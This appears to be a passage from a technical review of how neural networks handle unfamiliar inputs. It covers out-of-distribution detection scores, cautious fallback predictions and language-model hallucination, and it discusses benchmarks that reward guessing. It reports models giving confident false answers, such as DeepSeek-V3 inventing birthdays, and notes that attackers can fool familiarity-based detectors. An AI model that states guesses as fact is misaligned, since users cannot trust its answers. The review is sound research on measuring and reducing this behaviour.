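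Retraining would be a stronger test of whether predictions revert to the average training label or hit a ceiling near the highest one. If researchers raised the average label from 4 to 6 by repeating ordinary cases with high labels, predictions that revert to the average should move toward 6, while a ceiling would stay near 10. If they instead raised the highest label to 12 and kept the average at 4, only a ceiling should move. The table extends this comparison to the other explanations.

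| Explanation | What to measure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion to the average | Predictions after changing only the average training label | They move with the average |
| Ceiling at the training maximum | Predictions after changing only the largest training label | They level off at a new value |
| Smoothing from squared error | Average outcome among cases with the same prediction | It matches the prediction |
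| Biased sampling | Errors after adding the missing kind of case, with the same model and loss | The underestimate shrinks |

Biased sampling can occur with any of the others, because it describes a flaw in the data, not the shape of the resulting error. Researchers could test FourCastNet for a ceiling by repeating the cyclone experiment with cut-offs of 988 and 980 hPa. A ceiling should move with the cut-off, even if they adjusted the proportion of calm weather to keep the average pressure the same.

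*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) altered the input instead of the training data. It gave AI models the starting conditions of a 2017 storm in California, adjusted to resemble a future climate. In two of the models, nearly all the difference between the future and present-day forecasts disappeared within 24 hours. The future forecasts moved toward more familiar conditions, but those conditions were the present-day version of the same storm, which need not be close to average weather.

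Training data does not always set a ceiling on how extreme a model's outputs can be. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), researchers withheld the most extreme rainstorms from a model's training data, and the model still generated storms more extreme than any in that data. But generating a plausible storm is a different task from forecasting a particular storm from unfamiliar starting conditions.

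These experiments compare only the networks' outputs, not their internal signals, so they don't show whether shrinking representations cause the underestimates. Researchers could test this by measuring the length of Wφ at each layer as storms get stronger or crystals more distorted, as Kang and colleagues did for rotated digits. If that length kept growing while the predictions levelled off, shrinking could not be the cause.

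## Can small outputs warn that an input is unfamiliar?

If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak signals, a system could treat a weak signal as a warning. It would calculate a familiarity score S(x) for each input and send any input that scores below a threshold τ to a person or a backup system. The network would handle the rest.

### Measuring how well a warning works

Scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually overlap. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly. The most common measure of this overlap is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with a tie counting as half. Here the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.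 Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A system in use needs a single threshold. Researchers often choose the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. They call this share the false positive rate, though it is easier to think of as a miss rate.

Test results can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that tests typically contain equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas unfamiliar inputs may be rare in use. Consider a detector that misses 20% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 80 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so about six out of seven warnings are false alarms.

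### Confidence, logits and feature norms

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Putting a threshold on softmax probabilities requires no extra training, and new detectors are still routinely compared with this method. However, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that it helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem of "fooling images", unrecognisable pictures that networks classify with high confidence.

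A second score is the largest logit, maxₖ zₖ. Unlike confidence, it reflects how large the logits are overall. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar dog logits of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for everything else, which makes its confidence 0.50. An unfamiliar object with one logit of 4 and nine of 0 gets a confidence of 0.86. Confidence therefore ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog, while the largest logit, 12 for the dog and 4 for the object, ranks them correctly.

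The feature norm, ‖φ‖, is a third option. It ignores the class weights and measures only the length of the representation φ.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) compared several scores on *open-set recognition*, the task of detecting objects from classes absent from training. The table shows the AUROC of the first two scores.

| Images | Trained classes | New classes | Largest logit | Confidence |
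|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 |
| ImageNette, a small part of ImageNet | 6 | 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 |

Both scores are well above chance, so small outputs do help identify unfamiliar inputs. The largest logit is consistently better, but by at most 0.033. On the harder ImageNet classes, a new object still scores higher than a familiar one in more than a quarter of pairs.

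### Missing features rather than new ones

Dietterich and Guyer propose that these scores work mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects something new. They call this the *familiarity hypothesis*.

Training makes the features respond to patterns that help distinguish the known classes. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer of the features with positive weights in the final layer, and every logit stays low. This can happen even if no feature responds to what is new about the object.

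In the researchers' CIFAR-10 network, an image from a trained class activated about ten features above 1, compared with six for an image from a new class. To find out which features mattered, they trained another classifier on eight object classes and tested it on seven new ones. They blurred the object in each photograph from the familiar classes but left the background sharp. If blurring weakened a feature, it must have responded at least partly to the object.

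For the new-class image with the smallest maximum logit, that logit was about 7.5 lower than the average for familiar images of the predicted class, counting only features that blurring had affected. Features that respond to the object and have positive weights accounted for 6.2 of this difference. Across all 857 new-class images, such features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something obscures a familiar object. When the researchers compared blurred familiar objects with sharp new ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than chance. In another experiment, training a CIFAR-100 network on 80 additional classes raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886 on the original ten familiar and ten new classes. More varied training seems to produce more specific features, which new objects are less likely to activate by accident.

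This is good evidence about how the largest logit works, but the network may still contain information about novelty. A score based on logits makes little use of the "insignificant" part of the representation, which Zöngür and colleagues found more useful for detection.

### Why the length alone can work

The feature norm uses no class weights, so the familiarity hypothesis doesn't fully explain why it can detect unfamiliar inputs. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it behaves like the largest logit of a classifier hidden inside the network. They replace each class weight with its sign, sₖᵢ, which is +1 for a positive weight and −1 otherwise. The hidden classifier's logits are

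hₖ = Σᵢ sₖᵢφᵢ

For this argument, Park and colleagues measure length by the sum of the absolute values of the features, ‖φ‖₁. ReLU features are never negative, so no hidden logit can exceed this sum. If φ = (3, 1, 0.2) and a class has the signs (+1, +1, −1), its hidden logit is 3.8 and the norm is 4.2. The gap closes if training reduces to zero the features that have a negative sign for the correct class. Park and colleagues saw the gap shrink as they trained a five-layer network.

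They conclude that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms if the hidden classifier is sufficiently unsure about them, but this follows only if the unfamiliar features also match the sign pattern of some class. For example, if two classes have the signs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), a familiar representation (4, 0) has a largest hidden logit of 4 and a norm of 4. An unfamiliar representation (3, 3) has hidden logits of 0 but a norm of 6. An input that activates features from several classes can therefore look more familiar by its norm than a real member of one of them.

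Their experiments are more informative about when the norm works. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different labels. When every image had the same label, the norm didn't separate CIFAR-10 from other images. When the labels were random, unfamiliar images had smaller norms than the training images, but the difference didn't carry over well to new CIFAR-10 images. It did carry over when the network learned the real classes, or learned to recognise altered versions of the same photograph. A small norm therefore seems to be a useful warning only when training teaches the network to separate different images and group related ones.

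Familiar images also had fewer non-zero features than unfamiliar ones in these experiments. This is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's counts, which included only features above a given level. Together, the results suggest that familiar images activate fewer features than unfamiliar ones, but activate them more strongly.

The best layer for measuring the norm is less clear. Park and colleagues found that detection improved in deeper layers, but in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Yu, Shin and colleagues found that the last block of layers isn't always best.

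### When a small norm looks familiar

*Mahalanobis++* found larger norms for photographs of unfamiliar things, which is a problem for this score. Noise and single-colour images tend to have smaller norms than ImageNet images, so a detector that rejects small norms could catch random noise but accept a photograph of an unknown animal.

Some detectors rely on the opposite relationship. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature norm, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have longer representations. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that this division would make detection worse for networks in which unfamiliar inputs have shorter representations. It also cites results in which some trained classes had smaller norms than unfamiliar images and others had larger ones, so no single threshold on the norm would work for all classes.

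The *Mahalanobis distance* is an attempt to use more of the representation. It measures how far a representation φ is from the average representation μ_c of each trained class:

d_c(x) = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how representations spread around their class averages, so a deviation adds less to the distance in a direction where familiar images vary a lot. The detector computes the distance to the nearest class and rejects the input if that distance is too large.

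This method uses one Σ for all classes and assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution. In many dimensions, such a distribution would give representations of similar length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard Gaussian numbers has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths vary much more, both between classes and within them.

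Short representations can then pass as familiar, as a small example shows. Two equally common classes each have representations along their own axis, with lengths from 1 to 9 and an average length of 4, so the class averages are (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the lengths vary equally in both classes, the Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs by their ordinary distance from the nearest average. To accept the familiar representation (9, 0), the detector must allow a distance of 5, so it also accepts (0, 0), which is 4 from each average.

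| Unfamiliar representation | Distance to nearest class average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 8.9 | Rejected |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | Accepted |
| (0, 0) | 4 | Accepted |

The first two point in the same unfamiliar direction, but the detector flags only the longer one. Familiar images vary so much that the region the detector accepts includes zero.

The same thing happens in SwinV2-B. *Mahalanobis++* rescaled the representations of unfamiliar images without changing their direction. The detector rejected all the images when their representations were twice the original length, and accepted all of them at half the length and at zero. It would therefore work worst on a network whose signals vanish on unfamiliar inputs.

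Training strongly affects whether this problem occurs. One comparison used two vision transformers with the same architecture and pretraining but different final training on ImageNet, including different learning rates and alterations to the training images. One model had fairly uniform feature norms, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of the unfamiliar NINCO photographs. The other had widely varying norms, and the distance missed 69.8%, although this model classified ImageNet slightly more accurately.

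### What normalising the features changes

*Mahalanobis++* proposes dividing each representation by its length before calculating the class averages, the spread and the distances:

φ̂ = φ/‖φ‖

In the example, all the familiar representations become either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both (2, 2) and (8, 8) become (0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 0.77 from the nearest class. The detector can now reject both with a very small threshold. (The zero vector has no direction and would need separate treatment.)

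Normalisation reduced the miss rate of SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five collections of unfamiliar images, it reduced the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. In 17 tests with artificial images, such as noise, SwinV2 missed more than a tenth of the images in 10 tests before normalisation and in none of them afterwards.

The improvement suggests that differences in feature length often harmed detection more than they helped it. It also weakens one argument for the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that the largest logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because the logit uses only the features relevant to each class. In their tests, the distance had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.63, far below that of the largest logit. But they didn't normalise the features, and on the 44 ImageNet models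 the normalised distance was clearly better than the largest logit. Differences in feature length may therefore have caused at least part of the poor result they attributed to irrelevant features.

Normalisation also helps other methods. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that it strongly improves a detector that estimates how common a representation is, when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training data. *T2FNorm* (2023) instead normalises representations during training, aiming to increase the difference in length between those of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Training a network this way can make length a more reliable warning.

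A detector that discards length and uses only direction can't identify an input that is unusual just because a familiar signal is extremely strong. In the two-class example, (40, 0) and (4, 0) become identical after normalisation, although no familiar representation has a length anywhere near 40.

### Using what the class weights suppress

*COSTARR* addresses a different weakness of logits. When a class has a small weight for a feature, that feature hardly affects the class's logit, even if its value is very unusual. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this *attenuation* and propose comparing features both before and after the class weights reduce them.

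Suppose a class has the weights (1, 0.1), and its familiar images have an average representation of (4, 1). An unfamiliar image with the representation (4, 6) has a logit of 4.6, higher than the familiar average of 4.1. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives (4, 0.1) for the familiar average and (4, 0.6) for the unfamiliar image. These point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical directions). Before weighting, the similarity is only 0.74, because the unfamiliar image's second feature is much stronger than usual.

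COSTARR joins the original and weighted features into one vector, C, and compares it with the average vector μ_C for the predicted class:

S(x) = λ · ½(1 + cos(C, μ_C))

Here λ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the range of values seen in training. Like the normalised Mahalanobis distance, the cosine ignores the length of the representation, but λ depends on it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks with a measure that counts both correct classification of familiar images and correct rejection of unfamiliar ones. They chose each threshold on separate data, as an engineer would have to do before deployment. On NINCO, COSTARR scored between 0.693 and 0.788, which was 0.018 to 0.044 higher than confidence. The largest logit did slightly worse than confidence on NINCO in all five networks, whereas it did better in the open-set experiments. Unlike the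 measure used in those experiments, this one also counts classification errors.

Most of COSTARR's success seems to come from the unweighted features. In one comparison with ResNet-50, using a related measure, the weighted features alone scored 0.365 on NINCO and the unweighted ones 0.681. Combining the two gave 0.690, and adding the logit raised that to 0.699. For Hiera-H, an image transformer, all four versions scored between 0.807 and 0.812. The results support looking at features that the class weights suppress, but combining them with the weighted features helps only a little.

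### How the detectors compare on near and far shifts

Benchmarks often distinguish *near* shifts, where the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes, from *far* shifts, where they differ more obviously. The comparison in *Mahalanobis++* covers both. The near tests use NINCO and SSB-hard, a collection of classes similar to those in ImageNet. The far tests use plants from iNaturalist, textures, and assorted photographs from OpenImage-O. The table shows average miss rates over the 44 ImageNet models, so lower is better.

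| Score | Near shifts | Far shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Largest logit | 62.0% | 40.4% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| ViM, which combines logits with features in unusual directions | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance with normalised features | 52.9% | 23.0% |

Even the best score in the table misses about half of the unfamiliar images on near shifts. The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score. With normalised Mahalanobis distance, near-shift miss rates ranged from 28.7% to 71.8% across networks. The strongest network, a large pretrained transformer called EVA02-L14, missed 38.3% with plain confidence, better than the average network did with any of these scores. Its lowest miss rates were 28.1% on near shifts, with ViM, and 10.3% on far shifts, with the normalised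 distance.

Normalising the features doesn't always help. In ResNet-50, it reduced the miss rate on near shifts from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised the miss rate on far shifts from 32.2% to 43.0%. An engineer who expects mainly far shifts would do better to leave that network's features unnormalised.

Some recorded misses also come from mistakes in the tests. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found ImageNet classes in 20% of the Textures collection. If a detector accepted 95% of those familiar images and correctly rejected everything else, its recorded miss rate would still be 19%. NINCO's creators removed such images, and the normalised distance still had an average miss rate of 42.9% on it, so contamination can't explain most of the difficulty. *COSTARR* used different tests and did not compare its method with the normalised distance, so these results don't establish which of the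 two is better.

### Blind spots

If a picture shows a dog beside an animal that the network has never seen, the dog alone can produce a large logit. Dietterich and Guyer predict that a detector that uses the largest logit will therefore miss the new animal, although they didn't test this. They suggest locating the separate objects first and then scoring each one. That would help only if the system that locates objects also finds unfamiliar ones.

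New classes can also share many features with trained ones. A network trained on wolves may respond strongly to an unfamiliar breed of dog because the dog has the same ears, fur and muzzle. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". In the blurring experiment, the new-class images with the highest logits activated the relevant features more strongly than familiar images did on average. The network's outputs hadn't shrunk for these images, so a threshold on the logit didn't flag them as unfamiliar.

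The third blind spot is deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can fool a familiarity-based detector by making just one known class look likely. Dietterich and Guyer predict that existing attack methods could do this easily, and could also weaken the logits of familiar objects to cause false alarms. This fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that manipulated digits produced larger representations.

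Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. A detector that rejects weak signals assumes that unfamiliar inputs will lack the features it has learned. This assumption is reasonable for static from a broken camera, but much less so for a new species that closely resembles a known one.

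## Can the value a network falls back to be made a safe one?

Kang and colleagues suggest a way to get cautious behaviour on unfamiliar inputs without a detector, which would need a score and a threshold to flag them. The optimal constant solution (OCS) depends on the loss, which engineers choose. If they choose a loss whose OCS corresponds to a cautious action, a network that reverts to the OCS on unfamiliar inputs will take that action.

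### A network that learns when to abstain

The researchers demonstrate the idea with *selective classification*, in which a system can either name a class or abstain. They use the reward models from their main experiments, which predict a reward of +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, the OCS is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that has fully reverted to the OCS abstains.

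Partial reversion can be enough. Suppose the predictions for an increasingly unfamiliar image move in a straight line from the correct rewards to the OCS. After a fraction s of the way, the predicted reward for the right class is

1 − 4.5s

This falls below 0 at s = 1/4.5, or about 22% of the way. The predictions for the nine wrong classes only rise from −4 to −3.5, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward from that point on. Real predictions may not move in a straight line, and a wrong class could overtake the right one on the way.

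The method requires the predictions to approach the OCS, not just to get smaller. If every output shrank toward zero instead, the predicted reward for the right class would fall from 1 toward 0 but never below it, so the system would keep naming classes.

If a class has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for naming it is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Predicting these rewards with squared error is therefore the same as predicting probabilities on a different scale, then abstaining when no class is above 80%.

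### How large does the penalty have to be?

With K equally common classes and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer, the constant prediction for naming a class is

(1 − c(K − 1))/K

This is negative only if c is above 1/(K − 1), so the penalty must be above 1 for two classes and above 0.11 for ten. If the predictions again move in a straight line, abstention starts after a fraction K/((K − 1)(1 + c)) of the way.

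| Classes | Penalty for a wrong answer | Constant prediction for naming a class | Abstention starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Never |
| 10 | 1 | −0.8 | 56% |
| 10 | 4 | −3.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | −8 | 11% |
| 100 | 4 | −3.95 | 20% |

Increasing the number of classes from ten to a hundred hardly changes the result, but the size of the penalty matters a great deal. But a heavy penalty also makes the system decline to answer more often on familiar images. With a penalty of 9, it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, so it declines some images it would have classified correctly.

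Penalties for wrong answers must be larger when the classes are unequal in size. If 90% of a medical classifier's training scans are healthy, the average reward for answering "healthy" under the original scheme is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. That is better than abstaining, so the network falls back to "healthy" on an unfamiliar scan. The penalty would have to exceed 9 to prevent this. An engineer could instead raise the penalty only for missed illnesses. At 20 points each, the average reward for "healthy" drops to −1.1.

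The training data must also show what happens when an action goes wrong. For an image with a known label, we can work out the reward for every answer, but records of past decisions usually contain only the outcome of the action that someone chose. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug only when they expect it to work, and it works 95% of the time. If the reward is +1 when the drug works and −4 when it doesn't, prescribing has an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 in their records. A network trained on those records would fall back to prescribing the drug, because the records leave out the patients for whom the doctors thought it unsuitable.

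### The comparison on four datasets

As Kang and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, the predicted rewards approached the OCS and the system abstained more often. They then compared reward prediction with two alternatives on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS collections.

One alternative was a standard classifier trained with cross-entropy to choose the best action. In training, the best action was always to name the correct class, so the OCS gives abstaining zero probability. The other alternative was an "oracle", which abstained when a classifier's confidence fell below the best threshold for these rewards. The researchers first corrected that confidence with temperature scaling on the unfamiliar test data, which the other two methods never used.

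All three methods earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward predictor's lead over the standard classifier grew, and it was substantial compared with its gap to the oracle. The standard classifier did so badly because a system that always answers earns an average of 5a − 4 points per image at an accuracy of a, which is 0.75 at 95% accuracy, 0 at 80% and −1.5 at 50%.

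The researchers say their method is probably no better than the best existing ones, and that they only wanted to show how the OCS affects decisions. Even for that purpose, the standard classifier is a weak baseline. A stronger test would have let the classifier abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.8, a rule that needs no access to the test data. If its confidence falls on unfamiliar images, as the reversion hypothesis predicts, this rule should produce much of the same caution. The experiment therefore shows that a system benefits from having a cautious option, but not that predicting rewards is better than setting a threshold on confidence.

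The oracle, which the paper describes as an upper bound on the achievable reward, is an upper bound only for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number for a whole dataset, so a method that better separated right answers from wrong ones could get a higher reward.

### What does a language model fall back to?

Engineers can give a classifier an extra output for abstaining. A language model has to write "I don't know" as text, and this reply competes with every other possible reply. The default reply depends on what usually follows such questions in the training data.

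*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In its mathematical model, the training text answers a question about someone's birthday correctly with probability α and otherwise gives "I don't know". Suppose α is 0.9 for everybody, and a particular person's birthday never appears in the training text. To minimise its expected cross-entropy, a language model should then give "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and divide the remaining 0.9 equally among the 365 dates, which is just under 0.25% each.

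As a set of probabilities, this is a very cautious prediction. But the user sees only one answer drawn from it, and nine times out of ten that answer is a specific date that is almost certainly wrong but reads just like a correct one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

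They also prove a lower limit on errors of this kind for *calibrated* models, roughly those whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. The error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. The number of these one-off facts indicates how many others the training data missed. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that occur once, the simplified limit is an error rate of 20%. The full theorem subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, so the limit is only about 8% for a million examples, but 19% for a billion.

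This limit applies to a model that has learned only to predict text. Fine-tuning can give it a different default, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a model on unfamiliar trivia questions labelled "I don't know". They got a similar effect from *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that its own answers earn more reward. They gave Llama 2 7B multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. One version of the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, while the other lost nothing.

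A blind guess among four answers earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than the −3 one model received for abstaining but worse than the 0 the other received. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed at random more often, and the other abstained more often. The same pattern appeared on trivia questions with free-text answers. This is close to the 2023 proposal, but in a pretrained language model the unfamiliar training examples set the default, so a developer has to get the rewards right on those examples.

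### Reward models have defaults too

"I don't know" is a poor default for longer texts. A good biography of an obscure person should include only what the model has learned about them. Writing such examples by hand is expensive, so developers can instead train a *reward model*, a second network that scores the language model's text. The reward model also has to score unfamiliar statements, so it too needs a safe default.

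Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the familiar training examples, half the answers were correct. The predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers, and 0 when they all had wrong answers.

A default of 1 rewards a language model for making things up. Suppose a true statement in a biography earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, as in the researchers' next experiment. A statement with a 20% chance of being true is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2 points on average, so the language model should leave it out. A reward model that treats every unfamiliar statement as true would give it 2 points.

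The researchers compared two reward models, both based on Llama 2 7B. The standard one learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which could state true facts that Llama 2 could not check. Such examples teach a reward model that unfamiliar statements are often true. The "conservative" one learned from texts by Llama 2 itself, which were mostly wrong on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2. The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model to write biographies and summaries of books and films. The table shows the average fraction of true facts in the results.

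| Training method | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true facts as the one trained only on example texts, and far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come from writing less about everything. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on examples invented a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong only about the short films.

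Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a cautious default. Llama 2's own texts also resemble the texts the reward model scores during training, so the conservative reward model may have been more accurate. To separate the two effects, researchers could train both reward models on Llama 2's texts and change only the labels of the unfamiliar statements. The same automated fact-checker, FActScore, also labelled the training texts and graded the final ones, so some of the improvement could come from learning what FActScore accepts.

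### Tests that reward guessing

A model with a cautious default also has to score well on the tests that developers use to choose between models. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing factual errors.

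They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being correct is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. The four-point penalty for the image classifier corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

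*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests current models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its results for two of OpenAI's smaller models show that ranking by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. If a correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.08 points per error gives GPT-5-mini the higher score. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

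Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. It returned one of the answers if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The error rates in the table were calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct and wrong, one answer | Correct and wrong, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, before and after |
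|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% | 0.46 and 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% | 0.18 and 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% | 0.22 and 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% | 0.14 and 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it. With the penalty stated in the question, the check improved all four scores.

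The birthday example suggests why the check works. Two dates drawn at random from 365 rarely match, so a model that guesses usually gives two different dates. But if a model defaults to one typical answer with probability 0.9, two draws will agree at least 81% of the time, and the check will usually miss the error.

Telling the models about the penalty made their answers more cautious. Without the check, though, all four still scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

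Models can be much more cautious about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) asked each of 57 language models about 200 invented microbe species and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models correctly rejected the species in 66% of replies and assigned it to a knowledge group as if it existed in 33.6%. The error rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, which is much smaller than the leading models.

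GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the invented species but answered about 44% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. The species prompt included a way to abstain, which the basic SimpleQA prompt did not mention. An invented name is also completely unfamiliar, while a question about a real but obscure person may be partly familiar. Kang, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are partly familiar. Using the same prompt to ask about invented species and obscure real ones would help show which difference matters more.

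### When the default is not safe

A cautious OCS is useful only if the network's predictions approach it. For the manipulated digits and noisy portraits in the 2023 study, the predictions moved away from it. In the image classifier, a single wrong class with a predicted reward above 0 is enough to produce a confident mistake. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet characterise when and how much we can rely on reversion to the OCS.

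A constant action can also be dangerous. If a network learns to steer by copying human drivers under squared error, its OCS is the average steering angle. That angle is probably close to zero, so the network would drive straight on at an unfamiliar bend. The average can be unsafe even when every action in the training data was safe. For example, if half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average angle would send the car straight into it.

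Adding an option to stop or hand over control doesn't fully solve the problem, because the consequences of that option depend on the situation. Stopping is harmless in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. If stopping scored −0.1 points on average in training, the OCS for stopping is −0.1 everywhere, including on the motorway. Sequential decisions add another difficulty, because a cautious action now can leave no safe action later. The 2023 experiments involved only single decisions, and the researchers leave multi-step problems to future work.

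A regression model's prediction doesn't show whether the model has fallen back to a plausible average, unless the model also predicts a standard deviation that a user or another program could check. Where one kind of error is worse, an engineer could also use a loss that penalises it more. If the loss penalises underestimating a flood by a metre nine times as much as overestimating it by a metre, the best constant prediction is the height that 90% of the training floods stayed below, rather than the average. This default is more cautious but would still be too low for an unprecedented flood, and the same loss would also raise the forecasts for familiar conditions.

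Caution is also unnecessary where the training data already determine the answer. In Rocha and colleagues' example of a radial chirp, a wave whose spacing changes with distance from the centre, a model restricted to the right family of formulas could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. A method that abstains according to distance would have abstained on those same questions first, because it rated them the most uncertain. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident but wrong answers to them.
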